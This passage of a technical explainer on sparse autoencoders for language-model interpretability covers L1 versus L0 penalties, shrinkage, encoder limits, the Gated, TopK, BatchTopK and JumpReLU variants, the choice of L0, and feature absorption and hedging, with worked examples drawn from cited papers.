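Finally, the Gaussian noise has the same variance in every dimension, so an error of a given size adds the same amount to the loss in any direction. Olshausen and Field filtered their images first to even out the variance, because most of the variance in natural scenes lies in coarse patterns of light and dark, and squared error would have made their model fit mainly those. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by one constant, which doesn't change the imbalance between directions. High-variance directions also aren't necessarily important to the network. Apollo Research's *Identifying functionally important features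 with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning* objects to the standard loss because a feature's effect on squared error may not correlate strongly with its importance for the network's performance.

### Why L1 replaces L0

If features are either present or absent, the natural penalty is L0. Minimising it is hard because there are so many combinations of active latents. For example, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 active latents out of 1,000.

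The L1 penalty makes the problem tractable because, with a fixed dictionary, both it and the squared error are convex functions of the amounts. A convex function has no dips in which a search could get stuck, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest value. Among codes of the same length, the L1 penalty is also smaller for more concentrated ones. The codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same length, but their L1 penalties are 1 and 1.42. A penalty on the sum of squares would be about 1 for both. The L1 penalty also pushes an amount toward zero equally hard however small the amount is, so it can reduce it to exactly zero, whereas the push from a squared penalty weakens as the amount shrinks.

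But L1 and L0 can rank codes differently. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0), and each is present in the amount 1. They largely cancel, leaving an activation of (0.2, 0.6, 0), which has length 0.63. The true code uses one latent for each feature and has an L1 penalty of 2. If the dictionary also has three latents whose directions surround this activation, each at an angle of 15 degrees to it, they can rebuild it with an L1 penalty of about 0.65. The true code is therefore better under L0, with two active latents instead of three, but worse under L1.

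Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions that rule out such cases. One of them is the restricted isometry property, which Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain for SAEs. For every code $\mathbf{h}$ with at most $s$ active entries, the dictionary $\mathbf{W}$ must roughly preserve length:

$$(1-\delta)\|\mathbf{h}\|_2^2 \le \|\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}\|_2^2 \le (1+\delta)\|\mathbf{h}\|_2^2 .$$

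In the example, the true code has squared length 2 and the activation has squared length 0.4, so $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.8, which allows very large changes in length. Recovering codes with $k$ active entries requires the property for $s = 2k$, because two such codes can differ in up to $2k$ places. If the dictionary preserves the length of their difference, they can't produce the same activation. When $\delta$ is small enough, minimising L1 finds the one true code.

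For a random dictionary, the number of dimensions needed for sparse recovery grows as $k\log(d_z/k)$, where $d_z$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number active at once. With a million features, of which 100 are active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that about 920 dimensions are needed. Linear recovery, which computes each feature with a linear formula, would need about 20,000. Language models often have around 4,096, so sparse recovery looks possible where linear recovery doesn't. However, the estimate of 920 assumes that the formula's unknown constant is 1, so it indicates the rough scale of the requirement rather than an exact threshold.

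### Why the guarantee stops at a known dictionary

SAE training must find the directions as well as the amounts, and the combined problem is no longer convex. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An SAE can assign them to latents 1 and 2 in either order, and both solutions are perfect. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two best solutions would be just as good. Here, both latents have the direction (0.5, 0.5) at the halfway point, so the closest reconstruction of the activation (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. The two perfect solutions are therefore separate minima of the loss. Swapping the latents is harmless, but a loss with many minima can also have some where the directions are wrong, and training may end in one of those.

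The data may also not determine a single dictionary. As with the cat and car directions, a dictionary of mixtures can rebuild the same activations, so sparsity has to single out the original. Theorems discussed later give conditions under which it does. They require features that are sparse enough and occur in varied enough combinations. These theorems describe the best solution, which training may not reach. Nobody can check the restricted isometry property for a language model's true dictionary, because that dictionary is unknown.

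### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty distorts amounts even when the directions are perfect. Consider a single latent with the right direction and a true amount $x$ in the activation. The loss for an estimate $f$ is

$$(x-f)^2 + \lambda f .$$

Its derivative is $-2(x-f)+\lambda$. Setting this to zero gives

$$f = x - \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

or zero if $x$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a true value of 2 becomes 1.5. The correct answer would have no error and a penalty of 2, whereas 1.5 has an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5, for a total of 1.75.

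The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, an effect statisticians have known about since the 1990s. It reduces every active latent by the same amount, so weak features lose the largest fraction of their value. At $\lambda = 1$, a true value of 10 shrinks by 5%, a value of 2 shrinks by 25%, and a value of 0.4 becomes zero. An L0 penalty would add $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent regardless of its size, so the best nonzero estimate of a true value of 2 would be 2.

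Under the probabilistic account, shrinkage is justified when small amounts are more common than large ones and the measurement is noisy, because a reading of 2 is then more likely to come from a smaller amount plus upward noise than from a larger amount plus downward noise. Shrinkage becomes a bias when $\lambda$ is larger than the noise justifies, or when the amounts of real features aren't mostly small. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, treat the L1 penalty's side effects as a reason to change the SAE's design, and several newer activation functions avoid shrinkage.

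### What the encoder adds

So far, the amounts have been whatever minimises the loss for each activation. Olshausen and Field computed them this way, with a new search for every image. An SAE instead has an encoder that calculates them in one pass, using the same weights for every input. This is called amortised inference, because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all later uses.

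When the directions are at right angles, one encoder pass finds the amounts that minimize the loss. The encoder takes the activation's dot product with each direction, subtracts $\lambda/2$ and applies ReLU, which is the formula for shrinkage. When directions overlap, the right amount for one latent depends on what the others already explain. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 0), which contains only the first feature. With encoder weights equal to these directions and $\lambda = 1$, the encoder outputs 1.5 and 0.7. The loss is lowest at 1.5 and 0, so the second latent should not have fired. Different encoder weights can fix this because this example has only two latents in two dimensions.

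With more features than dimensions, no weights can repair every case. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this as follows:

1. Take $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, with $N > M$, and suppose that any two may occur together. Give the encoder each feature alone, in the amount 1, and record every latent's total before ReLU. This makes a table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns.
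2. For the amounts to be right, each feature's own latent must have a total of 1, and all other totals must be zero or negative.
3. Now give the encoder two features together. The totals add up, so the first latent's total is 1 plus its response to the second feature. It must still equal 1, so that response is exactly zero.
4. The same holds for every pair, so the table has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Such a table has $N$ independent rows. But every row is a linear function of an activation with $M$ dimensions, so at most $M$ rows can be independent, which is a contradiction.

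The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones. The proof leaves out biases, although O'Neill and colleagues state that the result extends to them. The result is also worst-case, in that it shows an encoder cannot recover every sparse code exactly but doesn't establish how well it might do on most of the codes that occur in practice.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and recovered amounts, from 0 to 1. When they trained encoders directly on the true amounts, an encoder with an extra hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse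 coding, which searches for the best code for each input, scored over 10% higher than the others. Part of that lead may instead be because a ReLU encoder can't output negative amounts. The true amounts came from a normal distribution, so about half would be negative.

They also trained three methods on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. They scored 500 latents from each by how well a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted where they fire.

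| Method | Normalised error | Average L0 | Dead latents | Median prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| SAE with a hidden layer in the encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6, ignoring tiny amounts | none | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer had lower error and fewer active latents, and its latents were more predictable. This counts against the idea that interpretable latents require a simple encoder. It doesn't settle Bricken and colleagues' worry that stronger methods might find structure the language model can't use, because the prediction score doesn't measure a latent's effects on the model. O'Neill and colleagues had not optimised their sparse coding for this scale, so its lower score is weak evidence about the approach.

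A better search for codes helps only if the dictionary is good. In O'Neill and colleagues' synthetic tests, searching for the best code performed best when they supplied the true dictionary, but only about as well as the ordinary encoder when it used the dictionary the SAE had learned. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same pattern on combinations of features that had not occurred together in training. A search with the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tried, but a search with the SAE's dictionary fell short because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. They conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck. Poor codes and a poor dictionary may be connected, since the dictionary adapts during training to the codes that the encoder supplies. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that using one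 encoder for all inputs conflicts with finding the best code for each, and studies the resulting trade-offs between faults such as absorption and dead latents.

### Encoders and the shape of concepts

The choice of encoder also limits which inputs a latent can pick out. A ReLU latent fires wherever a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so it fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie along one direction at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A latent can fire on the farthest alone, but any latent that fires on the middle one must also fire on at least one of the other two.

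*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out such limits for three common encoders. ReLU suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all others, as does JumpReLU, which sets totals below a learned threshold to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest totals on every input and suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the first limit on clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a latent fires on all of a concept and nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but never above 0.5 on a cluster closer to the origin that no flat boundary could separate. TopK did rather poorly on both.

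A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which spread out in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK brought the error for a cluster below 20% of its variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small $k$ worked for all five. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and kept the error below 20% for nearly all the clusters across settings.

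For comparison, Hindupur and colleagues built an encoder called SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance from a set of learned points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. On activations from the image model DINOv2, its best latents were the most specific for all ten image classes, and they scored perfectly on a few, including French horns and petrol pumps.

These tests somewhat favour SpaDE. The concepts were mutually exclusive clusters, which suit an encoder based on distance, whereas the additive model behind the SAE loss assumes that several features are present at once. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only exclusive concepts, and that SpaDE can split a concept into overly specialised latents. Still, two SAEs with similar error and sparsity can pick out different concepts because their encoders differ, so a low loss does not show which concepts an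 encoder cannot isolate.

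## How is reconstruction balanced against sparsity, and what if the balance is wrong?

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose how many latents should be active on a typical token, either directly or by adjusting the coefficient $\lambda$. More active latents allow a more accurate reconstruction but make the description less sparse. To see this trade-off, researchers train the same kind of SAE several times with different settings and plot each one's reconstruction error against its L0. The resulting curve is the frontier. The small Anthropic model mentioned earlier gives two points on such a curve, with error rising as L0 fell from about 82 to about 9.

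### Why the loss can't say where to stop

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the rate at which reconstruction error is traded against the sparsity penalty. At the minimum of $R + \lambda S$, a slight increase in the penalty $S$ would reduce the error $R$ by $\lambda$ times that increase, so the two changes to the total loss cancel. A higher $\lambda$ moves the solution towards the sparse end of the frontier.

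Minimizing the loss can't determine the right weight on the sparsity penalty, $\lambda$. If training could adjust $\lambda$ too, it would set it to zero, as with the flat prior described earlier. Setting the number of active latents, $k$, directly doesn't solve this problem, because the lowest achievable error never rises with $k$. An SAE with 20 active latents can do anything that one with 10 can, by giving the other ten activations close to zero.

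Neither end of the frontier is a sensible target. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) notes that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions. At the other extreme, an infinitely wide SAE could have a latent for every possible direction and reconstruct each activation perfectly with one latent. This would minimize both error and L0 but reveal nothing about the activations' structure.

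The best sparsity level varies between tests that don't use the training loss. Gao and colleagues looked for single latents in GPT-2 Small that could classify texts, for example by sentiment, and measured how many output tokens were affected when they removed a latent. According to Anthropic's summary, classification worked best at an L0 of 64 to 128, but the effects of removal were most concentrated at 128 to 256. Short token patterns described latents better when fewer latents were active.

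For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 5 and aimed to minimise the loss at that setting when they chose the learning rate and divided computing power between more latents and more training steps. The results given earlier, fewer than 300 active latents and at least 65% of the variance, therefore describe only the part of the frontier that $\lambda = 5$ selects. The effect of setting $\lambda$ to 5 also depends on how the researchers scaled the activations. Doubling every activation would quadruple the squared error but only double the L1 penalty, so the same $\lambda$ would give the penalty half as much weight relative to the error.

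### Four replacements for plain L1

The frontier doesn't show which balance is best, but it seems useful for comparing methods, since a lower error at the same L0 looks like an improvement. By this standard, several newer SAEs beat those trained with a plain L1 penalty, partly because they avoid shrinkage.

For example, suppose an SAE has three latents with directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. One token contains them in the amounts 3, 2 and 0.8, and another in the amounts 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The table shows the amounts each method would ideally produce when set to give an average L0 of 2.

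| Method | Setting | First token | Second token | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | λ = 1 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.3 | 0.7, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Gated | λ = 1 | 3, 2, 0.8 | 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| TopK | k = 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | k = 2 on average | 3, 2, 0.8 | 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| JumpReLU | λ = 0.5 | 3, 2, 0.8 | 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated SAEs separate the encoder's two jobs, deciding which latents are active and estimating their amounts. A gate computes a total for each latent and switches the latent on if the total is positive, while a second calculation provides the amount. Both calculations use the same encoder directions but have their own scales and biases. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's positive totals, so it affects which latents are active without shrinking their amounts. The on/off step gives the gate no gradient,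 so to train the gate, the loss also includes the error of a second reconstruction, made from the gate's totals with a frozen copy of the decoder.

In models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for comparable reconstruction. Raters who mostly didn't know which kind of SAE they were looking at found latents from both kinds about equally interpretable.

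In **TopK SAEs**, Gao and colleagues remove the sparsity penalty entirely. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest totals on each token, and the main loss is the reconstruction error. This makes L0 easy to set, whereas choosing $\lambda$ takes trial and error. To test for shrinkage, they froze the dictionary and the choice of active latents, then searched for amounts that reduced the error. The amounts tended to rise in L1 SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. Correcting them closed only part of the gap in error between the two methods, so the L1 SAEs must also have had worse directions or chosen worse latents.

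The drawback is that TopK keeps exactly $k$ latents for every token. In the example, it discards an amount of 0.8 on the first token and keeps one of 0.4 on the second.

To fix this, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across all of them, so $k$ becomes the average number of latents per token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so a token's result no longer depends on the other tokens. Some tokens used one latent and others more than 80. BatchTopK had a lower error than TopK at the same average L0 on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

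**JumpReLU SAEs**, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), give every latent its own learned threshold. Totals above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest are set to zero. The penalty is $\lambda$ times L0 itself. For any single activation, a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing, so there is no gradient for training the threshold. But the loss averaged over many activations changes smoothly, because raising the threshold slightly zeroes the few totals just above it. *Jumping Ahead* estimates this average effect from totals close to the threshold.

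Training then moves each threshold to the point where a barely active latent reduces the error by $\lambda$ on average. In the example, dropping an amount of 0.8 would add 0.64 to the error and remove a penalty of 0.5, so the latent stays on. Dropping 0.4 would add only 0.16, so that latent is turned off.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as Gated and TopK SAEs at the same L0. Raters found randomly chosen latents from all three kinds similarly interpretable. But JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and in JumpReLU SAEs these latents tended to be less interpretable. Fewer than 0.06% of latents fired that often in an SAE with 131,000 latents.

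Someone still has to choose a sparsity level for all four methods, either by setting $k$ for TopK and BatchTopK or by setting $\lambda$ for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs and then checking the resulting L0. Bussmann and colleagues had to vary $\lambda$ for their JumpReLU SAEs to get close to the L0 values of 16, 32 and 64 that they had specified directly for the others.

### A better frontier with worse latents

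In February 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a different attempt to prevent shrinkage. They replaced the L1 penalty on each amount $f$ with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. For small amounts this rises at the rate $A$, just like an L1 penalty. For large amounts it levels off, so there is no longer any pressure to shrink them.

At a given L0, SAEs trained this way preserved more of the language model's ability to predict text, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Far more of them fired very often, some on over 10% of tokens, and adjusting the constants and the architecture didn't fix this. The researchers set the method aside even though it had improved both quantities they could measure.

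Anthropic's researchers later softened this verdict. In June 2024, they scored 100 latents from L1, Gated and TopK SAEs without knowing which SAE each came from, and saw no discernible difference in interpretability. The TopK SAEs also had latents that fired very often. With $k = 100$, dozens of these seemed largely uninterpretable, but the results at lower $k$ were reassuring. The researchers concluded that the tanh penalty might not have been as harmful as they had thought, at least in large and very sparse SAEs. By January 2025, their recipe combined JumpReLU with a tanh penalty, and they suggested coefficients of roughly 10 to 20. The earlier result therefore no longer counts as a strong case against the tanh penalty, but it does show that an SAE can reach a better tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity while its latents get worse.

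### When the correct dictionary has the higher error

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with too low an L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat any reasonably low L0 as acceptable. The paper tests its claim on artificial activations built from known features, where the true L0 is the average number of features present.

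Their first toy model has five features at right angles, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started an SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained some of the direction of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlation was −0.4, they gained a negative amount of that direction. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of the "Harry Potter" direction because the two rarely occur together.

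The main toy model has 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a stated true L0 of 11. (The listed feature probabilities add up to only about 9.9, which the paper does not explain.) An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. One with an L0 of 18 mixed some features but still had many correct latents. When the L0 was 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

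Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE with exactly the correct directions and also limited it to an L0 of 5. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, its mean squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88, while the trained SAE, with its mixed latents, had an error of 2.73.

A smaller example from the paper shows how mixing features can lower the reconstruction error. Two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has amount 1 when present. Only the first is present on 40% of inputs, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the rest. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. With the correct directions, it misses a feature whenever both are present, so its average error is 0.4. If the first latent tilts to (0.83, 0.55), the SAE reconstructs the first feature less accurately on its own but the pair much more accurately, and the average error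 falls to 0.15. If the first latent instead stays at (1, 0) and the second turns to (0.71, 0.71), the SAE reconstructs every input perfectly but has no latent for the second feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result for a simplified TopK SAE without biases. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE can use, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the average error. Tilting one latent by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards a feature that sometimes gets left out reduces the error on the inputs where it is left out in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the extra error on other inputs grows only with $\varepsilon^2$. For example, if each feature present has magnitude 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error falls by about 0.2 on an input where the feature was left out and rises by about 0.01 on an input where the latent's own feature occurs alone.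 A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error.

The proof implies mixing even when features are independent, and always with a positive sign, but the trained SAEs showed no mixing without correlation and negative mixing when the correlation was negative. The biases may explain the difference, because an offset can already supply the average amount of a missing feature. Mixing that feature into a latent then helps only by correcting for inputs where the feature is more or less common than average.

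These results undermine the use of the frontier to rank methods. At an L0 of 5, a training method that always found the true features would have an error of 4.88, while one that mixed them would have an error of 2.73. Below the true L0, a lower error can therefore be a sign of worse latents. This problem goes away at the true L0, where the trained SAE learns the correct directions, but nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations.

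Setting L0 too low early in training can also cause errors that persist after L0 is raised. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong.

### Detecting an L0 that is too low

Mixing leaves a trace in the dictionary. If two latents both pick up part of the same third feature, their directions become more alike. For instance, if that feature makes up 0.3 of one direction and 0.4 of the other, and everything else is at right angles, the cosine similarity between them rises from 0 to 0.12. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the size of this similarity over all pairs of the SAE's $h$ latents:

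$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\right|.$$

To use the measure, a researcher trains SAEs at many L0 values and looks for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the main toy model, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed roughly there when the researchers put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which made the true directions overlap slightly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b. Since nobody knows this model's true features, they compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing on over 100 classification tasks. Sparse probing measures how well simple classifiers perform when they can read only a few latents. At layer 5, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best at around the same point. At layer 12, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 200 for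 BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the publicly available SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

In the earlier comparisons, Bussmann and colleagues ranked BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU on layer 12 of the same model, at L0 values of about 16, 32 and 64. If the best L0 is anywhere near 200, all of those comparisons were in the range where mixing can lower the error. Their SAEs had half as many latents, which probably lowers the best L0 somewhat, but in the toy model halving the number of latents lowered it only from 11 to 7.6.

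The estimate of 200 is imprecise because, at layer 5, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is nearly flat over a wide range above 200 and its lowest point lies somewhere in that range. Instead of the lowest point, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the bend in the curve where the sharp rise begins. They recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, alongside other tests where available. Using it also requires training a series of SAEs. A method for adjusting L0 automatically during training worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

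The measure also relies on the true features being nearly at right angles to each other. If related features in a language model point in similar directions, the dictionary with the least similar directions may not be the correct one. Sparse probing is a useful independent check, but latents score well on it by matching the labels people chose for the tasks, which may not be the features the model uses.

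There may not be one correct L0 for a whole dictionary. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed. They suspect that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others, because BatchTopK applies the same threshold to all latents. JumpReLU can set a separate threshold for each latent, and it did much better on sparse probing at high L0. In the toy model, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's 2025 recipe settled near the true L0 over a wide range of $\lambda$, so a poor choice of $\lambda$ may do less harm in that setting.

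## Why can the loss prefer wrong features?

Even at a well-chosen L0, the loss can favor the wrong features. An SAE that has a latent available for every feature and reconstructs every activation perfectly can still lower its loss by switching to a dictionary that misdescribes the data. This can happen with only two features if one never occurs without the other.

### Absorption with two features

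Suppose a language model has a parent feature for words that start with S and a child feature for the word "short". The child occurs only when the parent does. Their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has an amount of 1 when present. The parent occurs alone on 20% of tokens, both occur on 5%, and neither occurs on the remaining 75%. The table compares the true dictionary with one that uses a single merged direction when both features occur.

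| | True dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Amounts for the parent alone | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Amounts for both features | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Expected L1 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 |
| Expected L0 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 |

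The merged dictionary has the lower loss under either penalty, and an ordinary encoder can implement it. With encoder weights (1, −1), the first latent has a total of 1 when only the parent feature is present and 0 when both features are present. That latent therefore fires on every word that starts with S except "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this failure absorption because the specific latent absorbs the direction of the general feature.

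They also prove that an SAE can get there gradually. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (the true dictionary) to 1 (full absorption), with encoder weights $(1, -\delta)$ for the first latent and a decoder direction proportional to $(\delta, 1)$ for the second. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The proof lets the second direction grow longer without charging for it, which overstates the gain. But if we multiply each amount by the length of its direction, as Templeton and colleagues do, the joint case costs

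$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Training under an L1 penalty therefore has a downhill path from the true dictionary to the merged one. Under L0, the gain comes only at the end of the path, when the first latent switches off.

In their main experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four features at right angles to each other. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, with the same probabilities as in the table, the SAE merged that pair but still learned the other two features correctly. A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption on a slightly larger toy dataset, although it has no L1 penalty. Absorption frees one of the SAE's limited number of active latents, which the SAE can then use to reduce the error elsewhere.

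Less tidy data produced partial absorption. A merged direction fixes the ratio between its two features, so when the parent's amount varied, the parent latent sometimes fired weakly as a correction. With the child present, it fired at 0.22 when the parent's amount was 1 and not at all when it was 0.75. Absorption was milder when the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, with the parent latent firing at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

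### First letters in real models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models by asking Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of many words, a task where the correct labels are clear. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction in the activations, and found the SAE latents that best matched it. They used Google's public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

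No SAE's latents identified letters as well as the probes did. At low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones. At high L0, they missed few right words but often fired on wrong ones.

In one SAE, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S but did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Removing only the part of it outside the probe's direction had no significant effect, so the model was using the S component that the "short" latent had absorbed.

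The paper's absorption rate measures how common such cases are. The candidates are words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents activate. A candidate counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the answer points at least slightly along the probe's direction and has a clearly larger effect than any other latent. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that start with the letter and that the probe classifies correctly.

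This is probably an underestimate, since the measure leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The measure also works only up to layer 17, because after that the model moves the letter information to another token. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a broader measure that includes the contribution of other latents when the main ones fire too weakly.

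Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

### Split and composed features

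An SAE doesn't need a latent for a general feature if more specific latents cover every case of it. Suppose that every punctuation mark is a comma, a full stop or a question mark. With a separate latent for each, the SAE needs only one active latent per mark, rather than a specific latent and a general punctuation latent. After this "feature splitting", the punctuation direction is present only as a component of the three specific latents, even if the language model uses it as a unit.

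Some splits do little harm. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Both were easy to identify, and together they covered the letter. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and looks reliable on most examples.

Composed features can arise without any hierarchy. For example, objects might each have one of five colours and one of four shapes, chosen independently, with each colour and shape represented by its own direction and all nine directions at right angles. An SAE with nine latents can describe each object as a colour plus a shape, with an L1 penalty of 2. An SAE with twenty latents can give every combination its own latent, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. The loss is therefore lower with a single "red triangle" latent than with separate "red" and "triangle" latents.

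Till argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that an SAE may also use a latent for a combination of common features instead of for a rare feature. Suppose that an SAE has three latents for three features, and that features 1 and 2 sometimes occur alone but occur together on 10% of tokens. With $\lambda = 0.2$, using the third latent for the pair lowers the average penalty by about 0.2 × 0.59 × 0.10 = 0.012. The third feature then has no latent, so each time it occurs, the error rises by 1 and the penalty falls by 0.2, which raises the loss by 0.8. Ignoring shrinkage, the average loss is lower without the third feature if it occurs on fewer than about 1.5% of tokens. A smaller $\lambda$ protects rarer features but weakens the pressure for sparsity, and Till doubts that any value avoids both problems.

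Extra latents can represent rare features, but also more combinations of features. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represent new concepts. This trend may not continue indefinitely, since parent features return in very large SAEs under some conditions.

### Hedging

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes latents to mix features. Suppose the SAE has only one latent for the same parent and child, with the same probabilities. If the latent points along the parent's direction, it misses the child on 5% of tokens, for an average reconstruction error of 0.05. Tilting the latent toward the child, to (0.97, 0.23), lowers the average error to 0.038.

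Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs on this case. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the child feature as of the parent, as the calculation predicts. They call this mistake hedging. The tilt lowers the reconstruction error for the same reason as the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 was too low, but here the SAE has too few latents in its dictionary rather than too few active at once.

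A stronger L1 penalty doesn't fix this. The tilted latent fires on the same 25% of tokens as one that points along the parent's direction, so tilting doesn't change L0. The L1 penalty shrinks the latent's activations, but some tilt still gives a lower loss than none for any $\lambda$ below 2, the value at which a latent along the parent's direction would switch off completely.

The same is true when two features are negatively correlated, but the latent then includes a negative amount of the missing feature. A weak positive correlation is the exception, because a tilted latent also fires when the second feature occurs alone. In the toy experiment, a strong enough penalty prevented hedging in this case. When each feature had its own latent, these correlations caused no error.

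| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
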